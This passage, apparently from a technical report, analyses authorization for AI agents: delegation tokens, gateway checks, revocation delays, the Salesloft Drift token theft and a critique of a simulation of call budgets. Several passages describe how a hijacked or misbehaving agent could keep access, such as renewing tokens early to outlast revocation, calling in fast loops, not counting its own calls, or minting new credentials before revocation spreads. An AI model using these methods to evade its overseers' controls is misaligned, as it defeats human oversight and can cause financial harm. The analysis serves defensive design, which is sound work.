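        "amount": { "constraint_type": "range",
                    "min": 0, "min_inclusive": false, "max": 100 },
        "invoice": { "constraint_type": "wildcard" }
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The issuer field now contains a fingerprint of agent 0417's public key, and `cnf` contains agent 0982's key. The depth and maximum depth are both 1, so agent 0982 cannot delegate further. The `par_hash` field contains a hash of the parent token, which ties the child to one grant. Without this hash, agent 0982 could present its token under the wrong grant if agent 0417 held two similar ones for different tasks.

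For each call, agent 0982 sends both tokens and signs a short proof. The proof contains the token's serial number, the tool, the exact arguments, the time and a fresh random identifier. Niyikiza requires a proof because agents' tokens pass through model context, tool results and messages, where other components can copy them.

At 09:01:20, agent 0982 tries to pay $80 to S-1041. Moments later, it tries to pay the same supplier $340. The gateway checks both calls in this order:

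| Check | $80 payment | $340 payment |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens are within the size limits and have different serial numbers | Pass | Pass |
| The root token has a valid signature under a trusted issuer key, has depth 0 and has not expired | Pass | Pass |
| The child has a valid signature under agent 0417's key, and its issuer field matches that key | Pass | Pass |
| The child's depth is exactly one more than its parent's and within the maximum | Pass | Pass |
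| The child expires at 09:02, before its parent at 09:05 | Pass | Pass |
| The child's tools and constraints are no broader than its parent's | Pass | Pass |
| The child's `par_hash` matches the root token | Pass | Pass |
| The chain's length fits the child's depth | Pass | Pass |
| The child lists the tool, and all three arguments satisfy its constraints | Pass | **Refuse: 340 is more than 100** |
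| The proof has a valid signature from agent 0982, matches this token and call, and is recent | Pass | Not reached |
| The gateway has not seen this proof's identifier before | Pass | Not reached |

The gateway accepts the first payment and refuses the second, although the manager's original token would have allowed both. For every check except the last, it needs only the issuer's public key, which serves as the trust anchor. The last check requires a record of earlier proofs. If agent 0417 had tried to give agent 0982 a $1,000 limit, the gateway would have refused every call on that token at the sixth check, even an $80 payment.

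The sixth check matters more than the others because, with AATs, the gateway tests the call only against the last token's constraints. A bug in the comparison could therefore let through a child token that is broader than its parent. In a macaroon or a Biscuit, the gateway tests every restriction in the chain, so a looser rule added later has no effect. Niyikiza warns that a gateway that gets this check wrong provides no containment, and describes the comparison rules as novel. An automated search with up to eight constraints and eight values found no case where the rules let authority grow, and formal verification is still in progress. Neither the search nor a formal proof of the rules would detect a mistake in one gateway's code. A gateway could guard against such mistakes by also testing the call against every other token in the chain, which would take little extra work.

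### Lifetime and revocation

A derived token cannot outlive its parent. Niyikiza recommends that implementations cap any token's lifetime at 90 days and that companies set much shorter lifetimes. A root token should last for the whole task, and the token that an agent finally presents should last for about one tool call.

The short lifetimes at the end of the chain restrict agent 0982, but not agent 0417. If agent 0417 misbehaves, it can keep deriving one-minute tokens until the root token expires, which may be days away if the task is long.

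The draft does not cover revoking individual tokens. Niyikiza considers this limitation inherent in checking tokens without the issuer. The draft also does not define a revocation feed, and it leaves revoking a token together with all its descendants to a possible companion document.

### The Agent Authorization Profile

*Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) also puts an agent's rules in a signed JWT, but involves the issuer in every delegation. The February 2026 version of this Internet-Draft expired on 6 August. An AAP token describes the agent and its model, the task and its purpose, the permitted actions, the delegation chain and any need for human approval.

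The approval rules make AAP different from the formats above. The manager's token could contain this claim:

```
"oversight": {
  "requires_human_approval_for": ["execute.payment"],
  "approval_reference": "policy-id"
}
```

When the agent tries to make a payment, the gateway must not complete it automatically and must return the error `aap_approval_required`. The agent cannot remove the approval requirement, because the issuer has signed it. The gateway can enforce the refusal offline, but a person still has to approve the payment through another system, and Cruz does not define how that system sends the approval to the gateway. If the approval system is down, the payment waits. Niyikiza likewise leaves approvals to future extensions.

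To delegate under AAP, agent 0417 sends its token to the issuer and receives a narrower one through OAuth's existing token exchange method. Delegation therefore stops when the issuer is down, although the gateway can still check tokens that agents already hold. The advantage is that the issuer has a record of all derived tokens, which it can use to revoke them, whereas with AATs it may never have a record of agent 0982.

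| | Macaroons | Biscuit | AAT | AAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a service needs to check the signature | The secret root key | A public key | A public key | A public key |
| Who can derive a weaker token | The holder | The holder | The holder | The issuer |
| How the token expresses rules | Free-form conditions | A logic language | Nine constraint types, plus registered extensions | Named claims and limits |
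| Whether use requires the holder's private key | No | Usually not | Yes | Recommended |

Cruz uses inline rules but also expects online checks, and does not rely on expiry alone to end an agent's access. He recommends a token lifetime of 5 minutes for high-risk writes, with a maximum of 15, and requires a revocation to reach every service within 60 seconds.

### What an offline check still needs

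The gateway needs the issuer's current public keys. Cruz advises issuers to change their signing keys every 90 days and keep the old ones valid for another 24 hours. A gateway that cannot fetch the new key will refuse tokens signed with it. If the gateway never removes an old key, anyone who steals that key can keep signing tokens it will accept. Biscuit tokens can include a number indicating which root key to try, as the library source on Docs.rs shows, but the service must already have that key.

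A gateway that checks tokens offline also needs a reasonably correct clock. Cruz advises services to tolerate up to 5 minutes of clock error when they check expiry, so a 5-minute token can work for 10 minutes and a 1-minute token for 6. The AAT draft allows no tolerance for expiry, but a gateway whose clock is two minutes slow will still accept tokens for two minutes after they expire. It will also refuse honest agents, because their proofs will appear to be dated two minutes in the future and the recommended tolerance for proofs is only 30 seconds. A dishonest agent can avoid this refusal by putting an earlier time in its proof.

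The gateway needs software that understands every constraint in the token. Niyikiza requires the gateway to refuse a call if the token contains a constraint type it does not recognise, because skipping the constraint would remove a limit that the issuer intended. A company that introduces a new constraint type therefore has to update its gateways before issuing tokens that use it.

For payments, the gateway also has to record which proofs it has received. Anyone who intercepts a proof and its tokens can resend them for roughly a minute, which might pay the same invoice twice. Niyikiza therefore requires a record of used proof identifiers for any action with significant side effects. If all of the company's 5,000 calls a second were payments, each minute of records would hold about 300,000 identifiers. Ten copies of the gateway would have to share those records, or an attacker could resend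 the proof to a different copy. The check would then depend on a shared database, though not on the issuer. The record does not stop an agent from signing a second proof for the same invoice, so the payment system needs its own check for duplicates.

### What a token cannot keep track of

A signed token cannot record how many times it has been used, because its contents stay the same after each call. The AAT draft explicitly does not limit how many times an agent makes a permitted call. At 5 calls a second, agent 0982 could make 300 payments of $100 in its one minute, totalling $30,000, and every payment would satisfy the token's rules. Facts written into a token when it is issued, such as bank balances and supplier lists, also go out of date.

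A service can keep a count for the token, but this fails when several services accept the same token without sharing their counts. Suppose the manager limits an agent to $500 in total, and two payment services, A and B, each enforce that total offline:

| Time | Payment | A's count | B's count | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:01:00 | $300 through A | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| 09:01:05 | $400 through B | $300 | $400 | $700 |
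| 09:01:10 | $200 through A | $500 | $400 | $900 |
| 09:01:15 | $100 through B | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |

Both services enforced the limit correctly, but the agent still spent twice what the manager allowed. With ten services, it could have spent $5,000. Service A can't solve this by counting differently, because it has the same information whether B has paid out nothing or $500. If A accepts a $300 payment, the total may exceed the limit, but if it refuses, it may block a payment that the manager permitted.

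The company could give each service its own limit of $250. The total would then never exceed $500, but service A would refuse a $300 payment even if the agent had spent nothing. A shared counter would enforce the $500 limit exactly, but each service would have to contact it before every payment.

Delegation can cause the same problem at a single service. An attenuation check compares each derived token with its parent, not with the parent's other children. If an agent with a total spending limit of $500 gives ten sub-agents tokens with the same limit, every token passes the check. A service that tracks spending separately for each token would then let the sub-agents spend $5,000 in total.

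AAP tokens can contain limits such as 50 requests an hour, but services count requests separately for each token. In Cruz's delegation example, an agent with a limit of 100 requests an hour obtains a token for a tool with a limit of 50. The two tokens together could allow 150 requests an hour. Similarly, an agent that gets a new token every 5 minutes, each with a limit of 50 requests an hour, could make 600 requests in an hour unless the issuer or the service carries the count over. Cruz advises services to refuse requests when they are unsure of the count, and recommends a shared counter when a service runs on several machines, though a shared counter would still restart at zero with each new token if it counted per token.

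### Size, disclosure and differing interpretations

The reference token in the invoice example is 22 characters long. Niyikiza estimates that one AAT is usually 1 to 4 KB, and the gateway needs the whole chain. At 5,000 calls a second, a chain of two 2 KB tokens would add about 20 MB of traffic a second. A chain often won't fit in a request header, so Niyikiza advises sending it in the request body.

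Long lists make tokens grow quickly. A list of 5,000 approved suppliers, at nine characters each with punctuation, would occupy about 60 KB after encoding, just under the draft's recommended maximum of 64 KB for one token. A company with that many suppliers would do better to include only the suppliers an agent needs for its current task, or let the gateway consult the list.

Every service that checks a chain can also read it, because the issuer and agents sign AATs but do not encrypt them. Suppose supplier S-1041 runs a service that accepts agent 0982's token. The child token contains only S-1041's identifier and a $100 limit, but the parent token comes with it. The supplier would learn the identifiers of two competing suppliers and that the company's agents may pay up to $500 without further approval, which could help it set its prices. Under AAP, the issuer can remove details when it creates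 a token for an outside tool, much as it can in an introspection response.

Finally, each service interprets the rules with its own software, so two services may reach different decisions about the same token. Niyikiza tries to prevent this with exact definitions. For example, services must compare tool names character by character and convert arguments to a standard form before comparing them with the proof, so that `1.0` and `1` count as the same number.

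AAP leaves services more room to disagree about which requests a token covers. Cruz requires a service to check that a request is consistent with the token's stated purpose, which can be free text such as "research_climate_data".

The rule for overlapping permissions is also unclear. Cruz states that a request is authorised if any matching permission allows it, but also that the service uses the first match. Suppose a token lists the payment action twice, and a request breaks the limits in the first entry but meets those in the second. A service that follows the "any" rule would accept the request, while one that stops at the first entry would refuse it.

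The draft also names its claims inconsistently. The official name for the approval rules is `aap_oversight`, but the examples use `oversight`. Cruz tells services to handle both, but the claim is optional, so a service that looks for only one name could miss the rules and conclude that a payment needs no approval.

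## How long does a revoked agent keep its access?

Even a gateway that applies every rule correctly will accept a revoked token until the revocation reaches it. The agent keeps its access for the sum of four delays: the time it takes for someone to notice that the agent is misbehaving, for the issuer to record a revocation, for the revocation to reach the gateway, and for the gateway to refuse the agent's next call.

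Suppose an attacker uses a fraudulent invoice to hijack agent 0417 at 09:00, and the agent keeps making 5 calls a second. At 11:00 a supplier phones to ask about a missing payment. The manager takes ten minutes to identify the agent responsible and revoke its access. The gateway stored an introspection response just before the revocation and reuses it for another 30 seconds.

| Stage | Time | Calls the agent makes |
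|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | 2 hours | 36,000 |
| Recording the revocation | 10 minutes | 3,000 |
| Spreading it to the gateway | 30 seconds | 150 |
| Refusing the next call | Up to 0.2 seconds | None succeed |

Revocation latency is the time from when the issuer records a revocation to when an enforcement point first refuses a call, so it covers only the last two rows. In this example, it accounts for 150 of the 39,150 calls. If the gateway had been checking a newly issued 5-minute inline token offline, the agent could have made another 1,350 calls, about 3% more.

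Revocation can also fail at the recording stage. If the manager revokes the agent's access token but overlooks its refresh token, the agent can use the refresh token to get a new access token from the issuer.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

A 2025 theft of OAuth tokens shows that noticing a theft can take much longer than everything after it. The software company Salesloft runs Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Drift uses OAuth tokens to access its customers' Salesforce accounts, where many companies keep sales and support records. An attacker stole those tokens and used them without going through the chatbot.

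According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, its security notices page, the attacker had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the dates Google's investigators established for the thefts. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of hundreds of victims, used logs to reconstruct the attack against its own account.

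| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion at Salesloft begins |
| 8 August | The attacker starts taking data from Salesforce accounts |
| 12 August, 22:14 | The attacker logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 17 August, 11:11 | The attacker exports the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| 18 August | Last date of theft that the investigators give |
| 20 August | Salesloft detects a problem and, with Salesforce, revokes Drift's tokens |
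| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

The revocation came 12 days after the first theft, which is 3,456 times the lifetime of a five-minute token. Recording the revocation seems to have taken less than a day, since Salesloft announced the detection and the revocation in the same notice. The investigators say the theft continued until at least 18 August. If it stopped that day, even an instant revocation on 20 August would have prevented none of it.

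The export from Cloudflare took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so a thief with a newly issued 5-minute token would have had time to finish it. Shorter access-token lifetimes would also have done little against a thief who could use the refresh tokens to get new access tokens.

Revoking the Salesforce tokens left other credentials that the attacker might have taken still working. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, nearly three weeks after the attacker used them. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, and Salesloft had to ask them to revoke those keys themselves at each service.

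Poor communication can make everyone else slower to notice a breach. Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not disclose that tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare had no reason to connect the notice with its own account until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it three days later.

Drift's own traffic came from a known set of internet addresses, and Salesloft later told its partners to treat successful connections from any other address as suspect. A service that accepted Drift's calls only from those addresses could have refused the attacker's first call. An address check would not stop a hijacked invoice agent, which calls from its usual address with its own token. The company would have to look for unusual behaviour instead, such as a sudden run of payments to one supplier.

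### The worst case for each design

After the issuer records a revocation, how much longer the agent keeps its access depends on how the token is designed and checked. The delay is longest for an inline token when the revocation comes just after the issuer signs the token, and for a cached introspection response when it comes just after the gateway stores the response. The number of calls the agent can still make is the delay multiplied by its call rate.

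| Design | Longest delay | Calls by one agent | Calls by all 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline token with a 5-minute lifetime, checked offline | 300 seconds | 1,500 | 1,500,000 |
| Introspection with a 30-second cache | 30 seconds | 150 | 150,000 |
| Revocation feed polled every 10 seconds | 10 seconds, plus the time to publish the list | 50 or more | 50,000 or more |
| Introspection at every call | Any delay within the issuer's own systems | 5 for each second of delay | 5,000 for each second of delay |

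If a revocation comes at a random moment, the average delay is about half the maximum. A revoked agent would then make, on average, about 750 more calls with an inline token and 75 with a cached response. The AAP draft allows 5 minutes of clock tolerance, which would double the worst case for an inline token to 3,000 calls.

These figures all assume 5 calls a second. An agent whose model takes several seconds to generate each call would make far fewer. An agent that writes a short program to call the payment tool in a loop could make hundreds a second, because the model would not have to generate each call separately.

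If a company runs several copies of the gateway, each with its own cache, a revoked agent can still have calls accepted after its first refusal. With ten copies and 30-second caches, the first copy may refuse the agent within a few seconds of the revocation, but the last will keep accepting its calls for about 27 seconds on average. An operator who sees one refusal in the logs could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent has lost its access. The total number of accepted calls stays at about 75, since each copy handles only a tenth of the traffic.

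### A lookup can return an old answer

A revoked agent can keep its access for a while even if the gateway introspects its token at every call. Large providers keep copies of their permission records on many servers, and a change takes time to reach them all (eventual consistency). A server with an old copy will report the revoked token as active, and the gateway cannot tell that the answer is out of date.

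Google Cloud warns in *Access change propagation*, last updated in August 2026, that someone may still be able to use a recently revoked role. An edit to an access policy typically takes 2 minutes to spread but can take 7 minutes or longer. Removing someone from a group that has access typically takes several minutes and can take hours. Group removals generally take longer than additions.

In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a role assignment gives a person or program a set of permissions. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure RBAC* says changes to a role assignment can take up to 10 minutes to take effect. A managed identity is an Azure account that software such as an agent can use without storing a password. Changes to its group or role membership can take several hours, because the servers behind it keep a cache for around 24 hours. For ordinary role assignments, a user can force an update by signing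 out and back in, and a program can do it by refreshing its access token. That helps people who are waiting for new permissions, but a hijacked agent has no reason to refresh a token that still gives it access.

In a study for the security company Aikido, *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon measured how long Google takes to start refusing a deleted API key. An API key is a string that identifies a project to a service, and like a reference token it depends on a record held elsewhere. In each of ten trials, he created a key, deleted it, and used it to send 3 to 5 requests a second until Google had refused them all for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for between about 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16.

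Access declined unevenly after deletion. One minute later, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. An attacker can therefore keep trying until a request reaches a server that has not yet received the change. Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix". As he understands it, Google regards the delay as a known property of the system.

| Change | Delay before access ends | Calls an agent could attempt at 5 a second | Source |
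|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud access policy edited | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer | 600 to 2,100 or more | Google Cloud |
| Azure role assignment removed | Up to 10 minutes | Up to 3,000 | Microsoft |
| Google API key deleted | About 8 to 23 minutes | 2,400 to 6,900 | Leon |
| Newer Gemini API key deleted | About 1 minute | 300 | Leon |
| Google service account key deleted | About 5 seconds | 25 | Leon |

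The deleted API keys kept working for longer than a 5-minute inline token would have, even though Google could have looked up their status at every call. The 5-second figure for service account keys suggests that a large provider can revoke access much faster. Leon's trials sent few requests, so an attacker who sends more might find that a key works for longer.

These delays come from global cloud platforms, and a company that keeps its token records in one database could revoke a token much faster. But if the invoice company relies on cloud permissions, it has to add the cloud's delay to its own. If a policy change takes 2 minutes to spread and a cache then takes up to 30 seconds to expire, the change can take up to 150 seconds, or 750 calls, to take effect.

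Even a few seconds of access after revocation can matter if the agent can create another credential in that time. Leon cites researcher Eduard Agavriloae's earlier finding that deleted Amazon Web Services keys still worked for about 4 seconds, long enough to create new ones. Once an attacker has a new key, revoking the original no longer ends their access.

### A simulation of four strategies

In March 2026, Vladyslav Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, compared four ways of ending an agent's access in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*. He likens the task to a known problem in processor design. Each core of a processor keeps its own copies of values in memory, and when one core changes a value, the other cores' copies become out of date. In his model, a token is a copy of a permission, and it becomes out of date in the same way when the permission is revoked.

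The model gives each strategy an upper limit on the calls an agent can make after the issuer has revoked its access. The agent makes *v* calls per tick, an abstract unit of time:

| Strategy | How it ends access | Most calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The token stops working at the end of its lifetime | *v* × lifetime |
| Periodic checks | The agent checks its status at fixed intervals | *v* × (network delay + check interval) |
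| Pushed invalidation | The issuer notifies every agent that holds the permission | *v* × network delay |
| Operation budget | The token allows *n* calls, after which the agent must get a new one from the issuer | *n* |

An operation budget limits how many calls a credential allows before the issuer must approve more. Parakhin credits the idea to the OpenID Foundation's white paper on agent identity. In his proof, an agent that has made *k* of its *n* calls when the issuer revokes its access can make at most *n* − *k* more, however fast it makes them. It then has to ask for a new token, and the issuer refuses.

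Parakhin ran each strategy ten times in each of three scenarios, with a different random seed each time. In the first, a bank revokes the access of a compromised payment agent and the agents it has delegated to. In the second, a sales agent makes 100 calls per tick, and the issuer revokes its access at the start. In the third, an agent suddenly speeds up to 12 calls per tick, and a monitoring system that detects this automatically revokes its access. The table gives the average number of unauthorised calls per run.

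| Strategy | Bank | Sales agent | Sudden speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 29.9 | 6,000 | 2,950.8 |
| Periodic checks | 35.3 | 2,400 | 10.8 |
| Pushed invalidation | 14.9 | 500 | 108 |
| Operation budget | 32.3 | 50 | 16.0 |

The paper's main result is a 120-fold drop in unauthorised calls in the sales scenario, from 6,000 with expiry to 50 with a call budget. But the budget also makes the agent contact the issuer 120 times as often. At 100 calls per tick, the agent uses up a budget of 50 in half a tick, so it contacts the issuer twice per tick instead of once every 60 ticks. A token that expired after half a tick would need just as many contacts and would also allow at most 50 unauthorised calls.

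The sales scenario can't test whether the formulas are right, because the simulator applies the same arithmetic. The match between its results and the formulas shows only that the program works as intended. The agent makes exactly 100 calls per tick and nothing is random, so all ten runs of each strategy give the same result. Parakhin acknowledges that the fixed rate explains the lack of variation, but he still presents the match as confirmation of the formulas.

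One of the four predictions, the one for periodic checks, also uses a shorter network delay than the scenario specifies. The paper multiplies 100 calls by 24 ticks (a 23-tick check interval plus a 1-tick network delay) to get 2,400 calls. With the scenario's 5-tick delay, the result would be 2,800. The ranking would stay the same, but the comparison favours periodic checks over pushed invalidation, whose prediction uses the full 5 ticks.

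### What decided the other two scenarios

The operation budget did slightly worse than expiry in the bank scenario because of the scenario's settings. Each agent makes a call every other tick on average, so a budget of 60 calls lasts about 120 ticks, the same as the token lifetime. The issuer revokes access at tick 100, when both kinds of token are nearly used up. The results are consistent with three agents, one for each level of delegation, continuing for about 20 more ticks and making about 30 calls in total.

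The timing of the revocation helped both strategies. If the issuer had revoked access just after granting it, the three agents could have made about 180 calls under either strategy. Results under the budget varied more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 13.0 compared with 2.6 for expiry, because the agents used up their budgets at different times.

Parakhin also reports that the budget cut unauthorised calls 184-fold in the speed-up scenario. Tokens in that scenario last 3,000 ticks, 50 times as long as in the sales scenario, but the simulation stops after 300 ticks. No token expires, so the baseline of 2,950.8 calls depends on when the simulation ended, and a longer run would have produced a larger improvement. With the bank's 120-tick lifetime, expiry would have allowed roughly 790 calls, making the improvement smaller.

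The budget limits the agent to 16 unauthorised calls partly because of lucky timing. The agent has a budget of 100 calls and uses about 35 of them before it speeds up at tick 50. It makes about 49 more before the monitoring system revokes its access about four ticks later, which leaves about 16. If the agent had just received a new budget when its access was revoked, it could have made up to 100 unauthorised calls.

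Periodic checks did better than pushed invalidation in this scenario. Parakhin calls this result counterintuitive and attributes it to the short check interval of 10 ticks and the time it takes to notify all the agents. But the simulated checks ended access in less than 2 ticks, while the scenario's network delay is 10 ticks. The simulation therefore seems to apply the network delay to notifications but not to checks. With equal delays, checks would probably lose their advantage.

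Other researchers have started to overstate these results. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) repeats the 120-fold figure and describes Parakhin's paper as a formal proof that expiry fails at the speeds at which agents operate. Parakhin's proof shows only that a correctly enforced budget of *n* calls allows at most *n* calls.

The speeds are assumptions. Parakhin recommends that agents making more than about 10 calls a second not hold credentials limited only by time, but none of his scenarios tests that threshold. His ticks also have no fixed length, so the sales agent makes 100 calls a second if a tick is one second, and 10,000 if it is 10 milliseconds, as in one of his examples.

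### What an operation budget adds

At a steady call rate, an operation budget has no advantage over a shorter time limit. An invoice agent uses up a 50-call budget in 10 seconds, so 1,000 agents need 100 renewals a second, compared with about 3 for 5-minute tokens. A 10-second introspection cache would also allow at most 50 calls after a revocation, and would produce about 98 queries a second.

The budget is more useful when an agent's call rate changes unexpectedly. The next table shows the maximum number of calls a revoked agent could make at three call rates.

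| Agent's call rate | 5-minute token | 30-second cache | Budget of 50 calls | 50 calls or 5 minutes, whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a minute | 5 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| 5 a second | 1,500 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| 500 a second | 150,000 | 15,000 | 50 | 50 |

An operator can't choose a safe token lifetime without knowing how fast the agent might make calls, and an agent that is malfunctioning or under an attacker's control may make them much faster than usual. A call budget limits the number of calls per token at any speed. It also lets the issuer see when an agent speeds up, because the agent has to renew its token more often. With a budget of 50 calls, an agent that goes from 5 calls a second to 500 has to renew its token ten times a second instead of once every 10 seconds.

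For an agent that makes calls slowly, a call budget alone is worse than a time limit. With 50 calls left, an agent that makes one call a minute could continue for 50 minutes after its access is revoked, and one that makes one call a day could continue for seven weeks. A credential should therefore have both limits.

Renewals also take time. Parakhin's 2% overhead for a 50-call budget is the share of calls that trigger a renewal, not the time spent waiting for one. His sales agent makes 50 calls in half a tick. If it then waits one tick for its renewal, as his overhead calculation assumes, it spends two-thirds of its time waiting. An invoice agent would lose only about 1% of its time if a renewal took a tenth of a second, because it would need one only every 10 seconds. A faster agent could request its next budget early, but any calls left over from the old budget would then add to the number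 it can make after a revocation.

### Who keeps the count

In the published algorithm for Parakhin's simulation, each agent counts its own calls and asks for a new token when it has no calls left. A hijacked agent could stop counting, so the budget limits it only if the gateway keeps the count, as AgentCap's gateway does, and refuses the 51st call until the issuer has approved more.

The gateway also has to update the count before it accepts each call. Otherwise, an agent with one call left could send 20 at once, and the gateway might accept them all.

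Ten copies of the gateway would need a shared counter, because separate counts weaken the limit, as they do with spending totals. Since every call would then depend on the database that holds the counter, the gateway might as well check there whether the manager has revoked the token.

The limit also applies to each credential separately, as Parakhin notes, so an agent that holds four tokens with 50 calls each can make 200 calls after a revocation. Sub-agents with their own budgets add to that number.

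Parakhin adds that his bound limits the number of unauthorised calls but not the harm they do, since an attacker could choose the most damaging ones. For example, 50 payments of $500 come to $25,000. In the Drift case, Cloudflare lists only about 20 actions in its Salesforce account over five days, and one of them, the bulk export, took the text of its support cases. Downloading the data may have taken further calls, but a budget of 50 calls might well have covered them all. Even if the budget had run out, the issuer would have approved more calls, because nobody had yet noticed the theft.

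The company could set the budget according to what each call can do, with perhaps 50 calls for reading invoices and one for making a payment. With a budget of one, the gateway has to contact the issuer before every payment, as it does with uncached introspection. Small budgets also run out quickly if the issuer goes down. An agent making 5 calls a second would use up a budget of 50 within 10 seconds and have to stop.

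## What stops working when the policy service is down?

When the policy service goes down, agents with uncached reference tokens stop at their next call. The amount of disruption depends on how often the service fails, how long each outage lasts, and what the gateway does during the outage.

### The cost of one more dependency

Suppose the payment tool is available 99.95% of the time. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the tool is down for about 22 of them. Now suppose the gateway must also reach a policy service that is available 99.9% of the time. A payment needs both, and if they fail independently, their availabilities multiply:

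0.9995 × 0.999 = 0.9985

Agents' payments then fail for about 65 minutes a month instead of 22. At 5,000 calls a second, the extra 43 minutes amount to about 13 million calls. If the gateway also fetches the payment policy from a separate server that is available 99.9% of the time, the total rises to 108 minutes.

The total is lower if the tool and the policy service tend to fail together. For example, if they share a cloud region and all of the tool's outages happen during the policy service's outages, agents lose access to the tool for only 43 minutes a month.

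Multiplying availabilities for every call in a long task overstates how often the task fails, because failed lookups cluster in outages. Suppose an invoice agent makes 1,000 calls in 200 seconds. If the policy service's 43 minutes of downtime in a month are a single outage, the task fails only if it starts during the outage or in the 200 seconds before it, which is about 0.1% of the month. If each lookup instead had an independent 99.9% chance of success, the task would fail 63% of the time (1 − 0.999^1000).

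The risk therefore depends on how long a task lasts and how the downtime is divided into outages, and hardly at all on the number of calls. If *n* outages of length *D* begin in a month of length *M*, a task of length *L* overlaps with an average of *n*(*L* + *D*)/*M* of them.

| Task | Chance of meeting one 43-minute outage | Chance of meeting any of 43 one-minute outages |
|---|---|---|
| 200-second payment run | 0.1% | 0.4% |
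| Five-day employee onboarding | 17% | Almost certain |

An agent that works for days will almost certainly encounter a short outage, so it has to be able to wait and resume. Retrying fixes isolated errors within a second or two, but during an outage every retry fails until the service recovers. All 1,000 agents also stop at the same time, so the company can't hand the work to another agent that depends on the same service.

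### Surviving an outage and outliving a revocation

An agent with an inline token can keep working when the policy service goes down, but only until the token expires.

Suppose tokens have a lifetime *T*, and agents renew them at age *fT*, where *f* is a fraction between 0 and 1. At a random moment, an agent's token is equally likely to have any age from 0 to *fT*. It therefore has between (1 − *f*)*T* and *T* left. The average age is *fT*/2, so the average time left is:

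*T* − *fT*/2 = *T*(1 − *f*/2)

If the agent renews a 5-minute token halfway through its life, *T* is 5 minutes and *f* is 0.5. The token has between 2.5 and 5 minutes left, or 3.75 on average.

If the issuer goes down at that moment, the agent can't renew its token but can keep making payments until the token expires. The same happens if the manager revokes the agent's access, because the issuer then refuses to renew the token. In both cases, a gateway that checks tokens offline receives no message and has only a validly signed token with, say, 3 minutes and 45 seconds left.

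If tokens can be revoked only by letting them expire, the length of outage an agent can survive equals its revocation latency. A company that wants its agents to keep working through longer outages therefore has to accept slower revocation.

| Token lifetime | Renewed at age | Time left at a random moment | Average | Calls a revoked agent makes on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 0 to 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 750 |
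| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 to 5 minutes | 3.75 minutes | 1,125 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 13,500 |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 3 to 6 hours | 4.5 hours | 81,000 |

The first two rows differ only in when agents renew their tokens. Early renewal guarantees every agent at least 2.5 minutes of work after the issuer goes down, but it also lets a revoked agent make 375 more calls on average.

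A hijacked agent can ignore the renewal schedule and renew its token every few seconds. The token then always has nearly 5 minutes left when someone revokes the agent's access, while tokens held by agents that follow the schedule still average 3.75 minutes in an outage. The issuer can prevent this by refusing to renew tokens below a minimum age.

The next table shows how much working time an average agent loses in outages of different lengths. The inline tokens last 5 minutes, and agents renew them after 2.5 minutes.

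| Length of outage | Time lost with uncached reference tokens | Time lost with inline tokens | Agents with expired inline tokens by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | None | None |
| 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.25 minutes | All |
| 43 minutes | 43 minutes | 39 minutes | All |

If the policy service's 43 minutes of monthly downtime come as one-minute outages, agents with inline tokens can keep working through them and lose only the 22 minutes when the tool itself is down. If the 43 minutes come as a single outage, inline tokens only reduce the time agents lose from 65 minutes to 61. Availability is 99.9% in both cases, so a company choosing a token lifetime also needs to know how long the provider's outages last.

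Covering a long outage requires long-lived tokens. To keep every agent working through a 3-hour outage, the company would need 6-hour tokens renewed after 3 hours. An agent whose access was revoked just after renewing could then make 108,000 more calls before its token expired.

### What still fails with inline tokens

An agent that starts work during an outage can't get its first token. An agent that already has a token can't get a new one if its task changes and requires a permission the token lacks. Agents that delegate through the issuer, as in Cruz's profile, can't create narrower tokens for sub-agents.

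The gateway may also be unable to fetch the issuer's new public key. If it stores its keys only in memory and restarts during the outage, it can't verify any tokens. Issuers can publish each new key well before they first use it, and gateways can keep copies of the keys on disk.

An outage may also prevent people from revoking access. Microsoft's Entra Privileged Identity Management, which gives administrators powerful roles for a limited time, returned errors to some customers for more than ten hours on 22 December 2025. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the failures affected customers' own requests to deactivate a role, although some retries may have succeeded. Roles that were due to expire still ended on time. An expiry time already written into a credential can therefore end an agent's access even when the manager's request to revoke it fails.

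Agents can overload the issuer when it comes back. With 5-minute tokens renewed after 2.5 minutes, the 1,000 invoice agents normally send about 7 renewal requests a second. After an outage of 5 minutes or more, all of them need a token at once. If each agent retries every second, the issuer receives 1,000 requests a second, about 150 times its normal load. Agents retry requests that time out, so the overload can continue after the original fault has gone. If the issuer serves all the agents within a few seconds, they will all renew together 2.5 minutes later.

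Agents can reduce the surge by waiting longer after each failed attempt and adding a random delay (randomised exponential backoff). They can also vary the age at which they renew their tokens.

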